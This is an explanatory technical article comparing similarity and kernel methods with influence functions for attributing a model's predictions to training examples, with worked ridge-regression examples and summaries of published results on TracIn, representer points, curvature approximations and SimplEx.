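# Kernel and similarity methods for attributing predictions to training examples, compared with influence functions

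## Explaining a prediction by pointing to training examples

Instance attribution explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by scoring the examples the model learned from. If a model labels a photograph "cat", the explanation is a short list of training photographs. A doctor who doubts a model's reading of a scan can look at the training scans on the list, and an engineer who finds a mislabeled one can correct it. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) likens this kind of explanation to the way people decide by recalling earlier cases. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), cites user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other forms of explanation.

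Researchers produce such lists in two broad ways. One is to estimate how each training example changed the model's parameters, and the best-known tool for this is the influence function. The other is to compare examples in pairs, using a kernel or some other measure of similarity, without estimating changes to the parameters. The two approaches often return different lists for the same prediction. Some of that disagreement comes from crude approximations, but some would remain even if every calculation were exact, because one approach measures an example's effect on the model and the other measures similarity between examples.

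### What a trained classifier consists of

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which may range from one in a very simple model to millions or more in a neural network. Training uses a set of examples, each an input paired with its correct label, to search for parameter values that make the average loss small. The loss on an example measures how far the model's output was from the correct label. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model can classify inputs that were not in the training set. The test point is the input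 whose prediction needs explaining.

Two easily confused derivatives recur in this subject. The parameter gradient is the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the parameters. It has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Training moves the parameters in small steps in the opposite direction. The input gradient is the derivative of a label's log-probability with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed. For an image, it has one entry per pixel value and shows which small changes to the picture would make the label more or less probable. A 32 by 32 colour image therefore has an input gradient of 3,072 entries, whatever the size of the model.

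A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last hidden layer, one step before the output, produces a list called the latent representation of the input. Two photographs of cats may differ in nearly every pixel and still have almost the same latent representation, which is why many methods compare these representations.

### Relevance scores and kernels

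Every instance attribution method needs a relevance score for each pair of training example and test point. Hanawa and colleagues define the explanation as the training example with the highest score, though in practice users usually see the top few. Nobody knows the test point's correct label in advance, so methods that need a label use the model's predicted label.

A kernel is a symmetric function of two examples that equals an inner product of their feature vectors. The simplest is the dot product of the inputs themselves: multiply matching entries and add up the results, so that (1, 2) and (3, 1) score 3 + 2 = 5. Another common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also known as the Gaussian kernel:

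k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

This kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between inputs grows, at a rate that depends on the width σ. Its feature vectors have infinitely many entries, but *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that a kernel gives the inner product without constructing the features.

The choice of kernel can change which training example ranks first, even when the inputs are single numbers. Suppose the test point is 1 and the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. The dot products are 1, 2 and 3, so the input furthest from the test point scores highest. The RBF kernel with σ = 1 gives 1, 0.61 and 0.14, so the identical input scores highest. The dot product rewards large vectors as well as close ones, and it ranks examples by nearness only when all the vectors have the same length. Either kernel can also be applied to the model's latent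 representations. Scores computed on raw inputs do not depend on the model, and Hanawa and colleagues include them only as naive baselines.

### Three questions in one

"Which training examples explain this prediction?" can mean at least three things.

- **Similarity:** which training examples resemble the test point, by the model's own representation of them?
- **Decomposition:** into which training examples' contributions can the output be split, so that the contributions add up to the output exactly?
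- **Removal:** which training examples would change the output if they had been absent and the model had been trained without them?

The similarity question needs no retraining and, with the usual measures, no labels. The decomposition question concerns the finished model, and it can be answered only when the mathematics of the fit lets the prediction be written as a suitable sum over training examples. The removal question concerns a second model, which exists only if someone retrains without the example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask, "how would the model's predictions change if we did not have this training point?" The actual change after retraining is called the leave-one-out effect.

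Writers do not always distinguish similar training examples from influential ones. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, describe influence functions under the heading "Similar examples", although their introduction presents the same group of methods as showing which training examples influenced the prediction. Poché and colleagues define similar examples as the closest ones from the model's point of view, and influential instances as those likely to change the outcome if they were missing from the training set. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats the change in test loss when examples are removed as a natural "ground truth" for attribution. That is a sensible standard for methods that estimate the effect of removal, but methods built to find similar examples were not designed to estimate it.

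### An example small enough to solve by hand

The difference shows up in a model with one parameter. Let the model be f(x) = wx, a straight line through the origin with slope w, and let the training set contain three examples: A at (1, 2), B at (2, 2) and C at (3, 3). Ridge regression chooses the w that minimises half the sum of the squared errors plus half of w squared. The second term is a penalty that holds the slope down. The best slope has a closed form:

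w = (sum of xy) / (sum of x² + 1) = (2 + 4 + 9) / (1 + 4 + 9 + 1) = 15/15 = 1

The fitted line passes through B and C and runs below A, so the residuals (label minus prediction) are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. For a test point at x = 3, the output is 3, and the three questions have the following answers.

| Example | Residual | Dot product with the test point | Contribution to the output of 3 | Output after retraining without it |
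|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 39/14 ≈ 2.79 |
| B (2, 2) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C (3, 3) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

Similarity ranks C first, then B, then A. This model has no hidden layers, so the input is its own representation and the dot product is the natural kernel. C also has the same input as the test point, and its label matches the model's output, so most people looking for a comparable case would pick C.

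The decomposition follows from the derivative of the whole objective being zero at the best slope. This means that w equals the sum of each residual times its input, which here is 1×1 + 0×2 + 0×3 = 1. Multiplying w by the test input gives the output as a sum in which each training example contributes its residual times its dot product with the test point. A contributes 1×3 = 3, and B and C contribute nothing. The parameter gradients are −1 for A and 0 for B and C, so at the solution only A pushes the slope up, exactly balancing the penalty, which pushes it down.

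Refitting the line without each example in turn answers the removal question. Without A, the slope is 13/14 and the output falls to 39/14. The slope is 11/11 without B and 6/6 without C, so the output stays at 3 in both cases. The shortcut formula in *Prevalidated ridge regression is a highly-efficient drop-in replacement for logistic regression* (2024) gives the same result for A without refitting. The prediction for a left-out example equals its label minus its residual divided by (1 − d), where d measures how strongly the example's label affects its own fitted value. For A, d is 1/15, so the prediction is 2 − 15/14 = 13/14 at x = 1 and three times that, 39/14, at x = 3.

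Removing C, the most similar example, therefore does not change the output. Decomposition and removal both single out A, but decomposition attributes the entire output of 3 to A, while removing A lowers the output by only 3/14, about 7 percent. Without A, the line no longer passes through B and C. Their residuals become 1/7 and 3/14, and they now contribute 6/7 and 27/14, which add up to the new output of 39/14. A decomposition of the original model cannot show this change, because B and C have zero residuals in that model and so contribute nothing.

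Decomposition can disagree with both similarity and removal about the order of two examples, even when neither example contributes zero. Suppose we lower A's label to 1.55 and raise C's to 3.15. The slope is still 1 and the output is still 3. The residuals are now 0.55, 0 and 0.15, so A contributes 1.65 to the output and C contributes 1.35. But deleting A lowers the output by about 0.12, while deleting C lowers it by 0.225. Similarity now gives the order C, B, A; decomposition gives A, C, B; and removal gives C, A, B. In this model the leave-one-out effect equals the contribution divided by 15 − x². The divisor is 14 for A and 6 for C, because an example with a larger input affects the slope more and the remaining examples compensate less for its removal.

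These answers disagree even though all of them are exact, for a model simple enough to solve on paper. Because the model has only one parameter, each of the three rankings stays the same for every positive test point, so the example can't show how well a method adapts to a particular prediction.

### The same disagreement in a larger model

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found the same thing on real data. They trained a regularised logistic regression, a simple classifier with no hidden layers, on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They chose this model because its loss has a single minimum, so they could compute the quantities accurately. They then separately varied the behaviour to be explained, the change made to the training example, and the process by which the model responds to that change. Ranking training examples by the effect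 of one training step gave results nearly uncorrelated with ranking them by the effect after the model settles into a new minimum. Deleting an example and giving it extra weight also produced different rankings. Li and colleagues call this specification mismatch, to distinguish it from approximation error, and they report the same pattern in a small neural network for images.

Their analysis also shows that a dot-product score equals, up to a constant, the exact change in the output after one particular training step, which raises the model's output at the training example regardless of its label. In the ridge example, such a step of size η adds η times the training input to the slope, and so raises the output at x = 3 by 9η for C, 6η for B and 3η for A. Similarity, like influence, therefore measures the effect of a hypothetical change to training, though a rather artificial one.

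Similarity of latent representations ignores the training labels, which matters in practice. Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to a fifth of the images in a training set and tested which scores could find them. On a summary measure of precision, random selection reached 0.198 and similarity of latent representations reached 0.216, hardly better than chance. Methods that use parameter gradients, which depend on the labels, scored between 0.345 and 0.602. This is a strong reason not to use similarity to find label errors, but it matters much less if the aim is to show a user comparable cases.

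### Which approach takes up which question

Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change a prediction. Instead of retraining the model, they use a first-order estimate of how the prediction changes when the example has slightly more or less weight. Nearest-neighbour search in latent space finds training examples with similar representations. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a language model that retrieves training text with a representation close to that of its output, and they state that this is similarity and not causation. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced representer points, which decompose a prediction into contributions from training examples by extending the sum in the ridge example to the last layer of a neural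 network.

In *Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024) present HD-Explain, which scores training examples by their similarity to the test point. They build the kernel from the classifier's input gradients, so the trained model helps determine what counts as similar, and they deliberately avoid perturbing the parameters. They describe the top-ranked examples as those with the best "predictive support" for the test point, which sounds close to a causal claim, but the score doesn't show whether the prediction would change without those examples. Finding that out requires retraining or a good estimate of its result.

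## Influence functions: following a training example through the parameters

Retraining the model without a training example is the direct way to find out whether a prediction depended on it, but checking every example in a set of 50,000 requires training 50,000 models. Influence functions estimate the results of all this retraining from the original model alone. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s to study how much single observations affect a fitted model, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning.

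The argument for influence functions is that, once training ends, the data can affect a classifier's prediction only through the parameters. Two images may look alike, and even have nearly the same latent representation, even though one of them had no effect on the trained model because the model would have fitted it anyway. On this view, explaining a prediction by naming training examples means claiming that the model would have predicted something particular if trained on different data. People can test this claim by retraining the model, and engineers can act on it.

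Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They first removed most of the children who had not returned, leaving four children in the training set, three of whom had been readmitted. The model misjudged many children in the test set. Its learned weights did not reveal why, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. For one misjudged child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The signs of the influence scores showed that the three readmitted children had pushed the prediction towards the error, while the fourth had pushed against it.

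Influence scores can also pick out examples that a similarity search would rank low. Koh and Liang built a classifier of dogs and fish on the Inception image network. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were pictures of dogs, whose representations were far from that of the fish.

### Deriving the formula

Write R(θ) for the total training loss, including any penalty, and θ̂ for the parameters that minimise it. L(z, θ) is the loss on one training example z. Koh and Liang begin by giving z a little extra weight ε, so that training would minimise

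R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1 cancels the example's term in the total loss, which is equivalent to deleting the example. Koh and Liang average the loss over n examples instead of summing it, so they delete an example by setting ε to −1/n, but the estimated change in the prediction is the same.

The next step finds how far the minimum moves. Call the shift Δ. At the new minimum the derivative of the reweighted loss is zero:

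∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

When Δ is small, each gradient is close to its value at θ̂ plus its rate of change times Δ. The rate of change of ∇R is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Because θ̂ is a minimum, ∇R(θ̂) is zero, which leaves

(H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)) Δ ≈ −ε ∇L(z, θ̂)

The second term in the brackets is the example's own share of the curvature. It carries a factor of ε and so hardly matters when ε is small. Dropping it gives

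Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Finally, the chain rule carries the shift to the test point: the test loss changes by about its own gradient times Δ. With ε = −1, the estimated change on deleting z is

∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive value means that removing z would raise the test loss, so z helped. To explain an output instead of a loss, one replaces the first gradient with the gradient of that output.

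### The formula in the ridge example

The model has one parameter, so its Hessian is just the second derivative of the ridge objective, 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 15. A's parameter gradient is −1, and the output at x = 3 changes by 3 for each unit change in slope. The predicted effect of removing A is therefore 3 × (1/15) × (−1) = −0.2, compared with a true effect of −3/14, or about −0.214. The formula correctly predicts no change for B and C, because their gradients are zero.

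The dropped curvature term accounts for the whole gap. A contributes 1 of the 15 units of curvature, so deleting A leaves 14. Keeping the term would have given the exact answer, 3 × (1/14) × (−1), because the loss here is quadratic. A's share of the curvature, 1/15, is its leverage, the d in the shortcut formula for left-out examples. The true effect equals the estimate divided by one minus the leverage.

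Leverage can also make a ranking wrong. C has a leverage of 9/15. In the variant of the example where A's label is 1.55 and C's is 3.15, the formula predicts that the output falls by 0.11 without A and by 0.09 without C, so it ranks A first, as the decomposition did. The output actually falls by 0.12 without A and by 0.225 without C. In this model the influence estimate always gives the same order as the decomposition, because it is each example's contribution divided by 15.

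Three training examples are a harsh test of the influence approximation. The leverages in a ridge regression add up to less than the number of parameters, so with thousands of examples per parameter, most leverages are tiny and so is the approximation error. This argument doesn't apply to networks with more parameters than examples, and it is weaker when a whole group of examples is removed at once. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, show that when one example is removed, the neglected second-order term shrinks with the square of the dataset's size. When a group is removed, the term grows with the square of the group's share of the data. They removed half the training set of a logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that including the term improved the correlation with retraining by more than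 55 percent. In neural networks, estimates for groups were poor with or without the term.

### What the inverse Hessian does

The Hessian can reorder the scores when a model has several parameters, whereas with one parameter it scales them all by the same factor. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the training loss curves steeply in the first (second derivative 100) and gently in the second (second derivative 1). The test point has the gradient (1, 2), training example P has (10, 0), and training example Q has (0, 2). The plain dot product with the test gradient is 10 for P and 4 for Q. The inverse Hessian divides the first entry by 100 and the second by 1, so the influence is 0.1 for P and 4 for Q. P has less influence despite its larger gradient because that gradient lies along the first parameter, which the rest of the data constrain tightly.

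Koh and Liang showed the practical effect with a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful, because pixel values, and therefore the dot products between images, are never negative. The full formula marked many of these images as harmful. Leaving out the training loss exaggerated the influence of images that the model already fitted well.

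The Hessian of a large network is too big to write out. For a model with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang instead multiply the Hessian by vectors without forming it, which takes roughly as long as computing a gradient, and use repeated products to estimate H⁻¹ times the test gradient. They compute this estimate once per test point, then take its dot product with each training gradient.

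One iterative method, conjugate gradients, turns the inversion of the Hessian H into a minimisation problem. Another, LiSSA, builds the inverse from the series I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …, using a random training example for each step. If H were the single number 0.5, the series would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2, the inverse of 0.5. Ten LiSSA runs of 5,000 steps each gave accurate influence estimates for a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images.

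The alternative is to replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) break the usual replacement into successive simplifications in *Better Hessians Matter*. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and drops the curvature of the network itself. The dropped part shrinks as the model fits its training examples better. A block-diagonal approximation then ignores interactions between layers.

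Kronecker-factored curvature, or K-FAC, simplifies each layer's block further. The gradient of a layer's weights combines the activations entering the layer with the error signal coming back from the output. K-FAC treats these two as statistically independent, which lets it approximate the block as a product of two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two factors have a million each. A variant called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but re-estimates the curvature along each one.

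### Relatives of the influence function

Several methods keep the parameter gradients and change what happens to them. Write g for the training example's gradient and g′ for the test point's. For P and Q, the main variants give these scores:

| Score | Formula | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | g′ᵀg | 10 | 4 |
| Gradient cosine | g′ᵀg / (‖g′‖ ‖g‖) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Influence function | g′ᵀH⁻¹g | 0.1 | 4 |
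| θ-relative influence | g′ᵀH⁻¹g / ‖H⁻¹g‖ | 1 | 2 |
| ℓ-relative influence | g′ᵀH⁻¹g / √(gᵀH⁻¹g) | 0.1 | 2 |

The gradient dot product omits the Hessian, and the cosine of the gradients also divides out their lengths. Both are similarity measures that use parameter gradients as feature vectors. The influence function is also a similarity measure: when H has positive curvature in every direction, g′ᵀH⁻¹g is an inner product of transformed gradients and therefore a kernel. It differs from methods that compare inputs or latent representations in its features and in its derivation, which ties the score to a change in the training data.

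Gradient length matters because examples that the model fits badly have large gradients. If Q's gradient were ten times longer, its influence would rise from 4 to 40, while its cosine and both relative scores would stay the same. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, introduced relative influence after noticing that outliers and mislabeled examples kept being used to explain many different predictions. Their method selects the example that most changes the test loss for a fixed change to the model. The θ version limits the change in the parameters, and the ℓ version limits the expected squared change in the loss.

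Using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Barshan and colleagues collected the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 test images. Influence functions returned only 4,869 distinct examples, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. Relative influence returned 26,430, with an average of 0.928. However, in a logistic regression on MNIST, deleting the top example chosen by relative influence changed the model only about a tenth as much as deleting the one chosen by ordinary influence. Relative influence therefore comes closer to finding what users of similarity methods want, a typical example that fits the particular test point, but is less closely tied to the leave-one-out effect.

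TracIn discards the idea of removal altogether and follows the training run instead. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start with training that uses one example per step. They credit each example with the fall in the test loss on the steps that used it. These credits add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss, so the ideal version of TracIn is a decomposition, though of the training history and not of the final output. In practice, Pruthi and colleagues approximate each step by the step size times g′ᵀg and add up the results over a few saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints:

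TracIn(z, z_test) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z_test, θₜ)

TracIn needs no Hessian and no converged model, but it does need checkpoints, and its scores depend on which ones are used. Suppose the ridge line starts with a slope of zero. The gradients of A, B and C are then −2, −4 and −9, so in a small first step of size η they raise the output at x = 3 by 6η, 12η and 27η respectively. At the end of training, only A still has a gradient. TracIn credits C for its early effect on the output, which a score from the final model does not capture. Many users keep only the last checkpoint to save effort, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that this reduces TracIn to the gradient dot product.

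Pruthi and colleagues also object to measuring an example's influence by removing it. If a dataset holds two copies of an image, deleting one probably changes nothing, even though the pair may have shaped the prediction. This is a weakness of the leave-one-out effect as a measure of responsibility, but the effect is still useful to someone deciding whether to delete one copy. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels corrupted, TracIn found more than 80 percent of the bad labels in the first fifth of its ranking, while influence functions and representer points each found less than half. All three methods used only the last layer, so the comparison provides little evidence about influence functions computed on a whole network.

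Random projection compresses the gradients before they are compared, by multiplying each one by the same random matrix, which has far fewer rows than columns. If the matrix's entries are suitably scaled, the dot product of two compressed gradients equals that of the originals on average, and the error shrinks as the number of rows increases. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a well-known method that compresses gradients, and TrackStar is a later one for language models. TrackStar also corrects for curvature, using the matrix of average products between the entries of the compressed gradients in place of the Hessian.

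Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compress gradients and then leave out the curvature correction. They argue that they only need to rank examples for removal, not calibrate their effects. That argument is incomplete, since the inverse Hessian changes rankings as well as magnitudes, as P and Q show. Their results support the shortcut better, because filtering a fine-tuning dataset with it made the resulting language models harder to attack.

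### What the formula estimates in a deep network

The derivation assumed that the training loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction, and that training reached its single minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty meets these conditions, but deep networks usually do not. Many are not smooth everywhere because they use ReLUs, units whose output has a sharp corner at zero. Where the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse. Where it curves downwards, the inverse exists but no longer describes movement to a new minimum. If training stops early, the ∇R(θ̂) term that the derivation dropped is not zero. When many sets of parameters fit the data equally well, retraining may produce different parameters for reasons unrelated to the missing example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that the formula then has no unique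 response to approximate.

Practitioners make the calculation possible by using the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never curves downwards for the usual losses, and by adding a small number λ to its diagonal, a step called damping. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined what the repaired formula estimates. They traced its mismatch with retraining to five sources, three of which concern the target:

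- **Warm start:** retraining normally begins from the initial parameters, whereas the formula describes a move away from the trained ones.
- **Proximity:** damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- **Non-convergence:** a network that stopped training early would keep changing if training resumed, with or without the deleted example, and the formula leaves that drift out.

The other two sources are approximation errors. The formula treats a curved response as a straight line, and the iterative solver only approximates the inverse. In penalised logistic regression, all five sources were small. In every kind of neural network that Bae and colleagues tried, from small image classifiers to a two-layer language model, the three differences in target contributed more than the two errors.

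They then defined a quantity that the damped formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function. Let θˢ be the trained parameters, converged or not, and f(θ, xᵢ) the model's output on training input i. For a chosen ε, the function gives the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Deletion corresponds to ε = 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the deleted example, and the last term keeps the parameters near their old values. The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training set. It measures them with the Bregman divergence, which compares the loss at a new output y with a straight-line forecast from the old output yˢ:

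D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

When the loss is half the squared error, this equals ½(y − yˢ)², so the target is the model's old prediction instead of the true label. The minimum is therefore a model that fits the deleted example less well but otherwise behaves much as before. In the ridge example, with sums in place of averages and λ equal to the ridge penalty of 1, deleting A gives a slope of 13/14, exactly the same as retraining.

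In neural networks the two quantities come apart. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates of the change in test loss with three measured changes. These are their correlations on MNIST, with Pearson's coefficient first and the rank correlation second:

| Measured change | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
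|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the initial parameters | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
| Retraining from the trained parameters | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| Proximal Bregman response | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

Twenty deletions are too few to estimate the weaker correlations precisely, but the difference between the last row and the others is too large to be sampling error. Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 with retraining for an unconverged convolutional network. Their test was easier because the network had only 2,616 parameters, retraining started from their trained values, and they measured the 100 most influential examples instead of random ones.

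Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining without an example, and that common uses, such as finding mislabeled examples, do not depend on exact retraining. They also argue that it is better to leave out the drift from further training, because it is unrelated to the deleted example. This argument is persuasive for finding errors in the data, but less so for the original goal of estimating what the model would have predicted if it had never seen an example. An example that mattered early in training, because it influenced what the network learned later, may have little effect on a response that holds the finished model's predictions nearly fixed.

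Later authors have largely accepted the new target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the damped score as the exact influence on this target, not as a poor approximation to retraining. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) even uses the proximal Bregman response as the reference for accuracy, so a method can score well against it and still predict retraining badly.

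### Whether better curvature helps

A more accurate Hessian might not help if the formula fails to predict retraining mainly because it estimates a different quantity. To test whether it helps, Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and computed influence scores with the exact Hessian and with each successive simplification. They then retrained about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data, averaging over random seeds, and measured how well the scores predicted the results.

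More accurate curvature gave better predictions. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. But the size of an approximation error did not reliably indicate how much it reduced prediction quality. After 10 passes through the data, switching from the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix caused under 4 percent of the total approximation error but about 72 percent of the total loss in prediction quality. After 1,000 passes, that switch accounted for about 5 percent of the loss. Differences in prediction quality between the methods were smaller near convergence and larger in deeper networks.

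A more accurate curvature approximation is therefore worth some effort, even though the influence formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining. Hong and colleagues tested no convolutional networks or transformers, the architecture behind current language models, so it is uncertain how far their result carries over. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested language models similar to GPT-2 and saw no clear improvement from EK-FAC's correction over plain K-FAC. They checked whether the top-ranked sentences contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, not whether the scores predicted the outcome of retraining, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

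*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse Hessian with a covariance. The method samples many sets of parameters near the trained ones and measures how closely the loss on the training example and the quantity at the test point vary together. Because the samples follow the actual shape of the loss, the estimate can reflect features that a single matrix of second derivatives misses.

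## Nearest neighbours and representer points: comparing examples in latent space

A classifier computes its prediction from the latent representation alone. For each class, the last layer multiplies the entries of the representation by a set of weights and adds up the results to get a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If two photographs have the same latent representation, they get the same probabilities, however different their pixels are. Examples are compared in latent space because the model makes similar predictions for those that are close together there.

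Let h and h′ be the representations of two examples, and let w be the weights for one class. The examples' logits for that class differ by w·(h − h′), whose size is at most the length of w times the distance between h and h′. A close enough neighbour must therefore have nearly the same logit for every class. Distances between raw images don't give a similarly useful guarantee, because the earlier layers can turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the representation.

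The comparison also takes little compute and makes few assumptions. With the training set's representations stored, a new test point needs one forward pass through the network and a search. The search uses no derivatives, labels or Hessian, and it works equally well whether or not training converged.

The inequality doesn't hold in reverse. A network with ten classes and a 512-dimensional latent space computes its logits from at most ten directions in that space. If two examples differ only at right angles to those directions, they get identical predictions, but the difference still counts in full towards the distance between them. The choice of nearest neighbours therefore depends partly on similarities and differences that don't affect the prediction.

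### Euclidean distance, cosine and dot product

Poché and colleagues credit Caruana and colleagues with proposing Euclidean distance between last-hidden-layer activations as a similarity measure that takes the model into account. They credit Papernot and McDaniel, among others, with searching latent space by cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths. The dot product is a third option. These measures can disagree even in two dimensions. Suppose a two-class classifier has a single logit with weights (1, −1.5) and predicts the first class when the logit is positive. The test point has representation (2, 1), which gives a logit of 0.5.

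| Training example | Representation | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Dot product | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (2, 2) | 1 | 0.95 | 6 | −1 |
| E | (4, 2) | 2.24 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| F | (6, 1) | 4 | 0.96 | 13 | 4.5 |

D is the closest example by Euclidean distance, E has the highest cosine similarity and F has the largest dot product. The model puts D in the other class, which the inequality allows because the test point is near the decision boundary. Poché and colleagues warn that such an example confuses users, who expect a similar case to support the prediction. Searching only among training examples with the same predicted class would avoid this confusion, but it would also hide that the test point is near the boundary.

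E points in the same direction as the test point and is twice as long, so its logit is twice as large. With no constant terms in the last layer, two such examples always get the same predicted class, but the model is more confident about the longer one. Cosine similarity ignores this difference. The dot product favours F mainly because F is long. But a weighted sum of dot products can reproduce a logit exactly, and representer points use this property.

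All of these searches return a nearest example, even when it is far from the test example. Poché and colleagues note that the retrieved cases may have little relevance where the training data are sparse. Users may also misread a good match. If the test image and its neighbour both show something red and round, a person may think the colour matters when the model relies on the shape.

One response is to compare the features' contributions to the prediction instead of the features themselves. Kenny and Keane's method COLE does this by searching for neighbours among saliency maps, which score each part of an input by its importance to the output. This reduces the weight of features that contribute little to the prediction, but the explanation is only as reliable as the saliency maps. Poché and colleagues cite researchers who question whether such maps capture how a network works.

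### Retrieving a language model's training text

Madsen and colleagues explain an output of their language model, Steerling-8B, partly by retrieving training passages with similar representations. They label the limit of this kind of explanation "Similarity not causation" and claim only that the model represents the passages and the output similarly. Their other two kinds of explanation identify the parts of the prompt and the concepts that affected the output, and they treat both as causal.

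This modest claim holds only if the similarity scores reflect the model's own representation rather than an outside measure. Madsen and colleagues say this is automatically true when retrieval and prediction use the same encoder.

Steerling-8B doesn't meet that condition. Its index stores about 11 billion passages, each as a vector of 1,024 numbers. The vectors come from a separate, much smaller embedding model that the team had already run over the corpus to label it with concepts. To search the index, they average Steerling's internal vectors over a passage of output, use a small trained network to map the average into the embedding model's space, and rank the indexed passages by cosine similarity. The ranking therefore depends on which passages the embedding model places close together and how well the mapping works, as well as on Steerling's representation.

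Their accuracy test used 1,000 passages from the index as queries, and for 96.8 percent of them the search returned the same passage among its top ten results. This shows that compressing each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64 did little damage to the search. It doesn't show how well the mapping works, because the queries were already in the embedding model's space and never went through the mapping.

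Madsen and colleagues also find it hard to keep similarity and influence apart. They describe the retrieval system as finding the most influential training examples and call it a scalable proxy for influence, though not a causal account. Calling it a proxy for influence, rather than only a measure of similarity, requires evidence that similar passages tend to be influential.

### SimplEx: rebuilding a representation from examples

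A list of neighbours doesn't show how much each neighbour accounts for, or whether the list as a whole accounts for the prediction. SimplEx, which Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, introduced, addresses both gaps. The user chooses a set of reference examples, the corpus, and SimplEx rebuilds the test point's representation h as a weighted average of the corpus representations:

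ĥ = Σ w_c h_c, with every w_c ≥ 0 and Σ w_c = 1

SimplEx chooses the weights that bring ĥ as close as possible to h. Because the last layer is linear, the same weights combine the corpus examples' logits into an approximation of the test point's logits. The remaining distance between h and ĥ, called the residual, limits the error in that approximation, by the same reasoning as for nearest neighbours.

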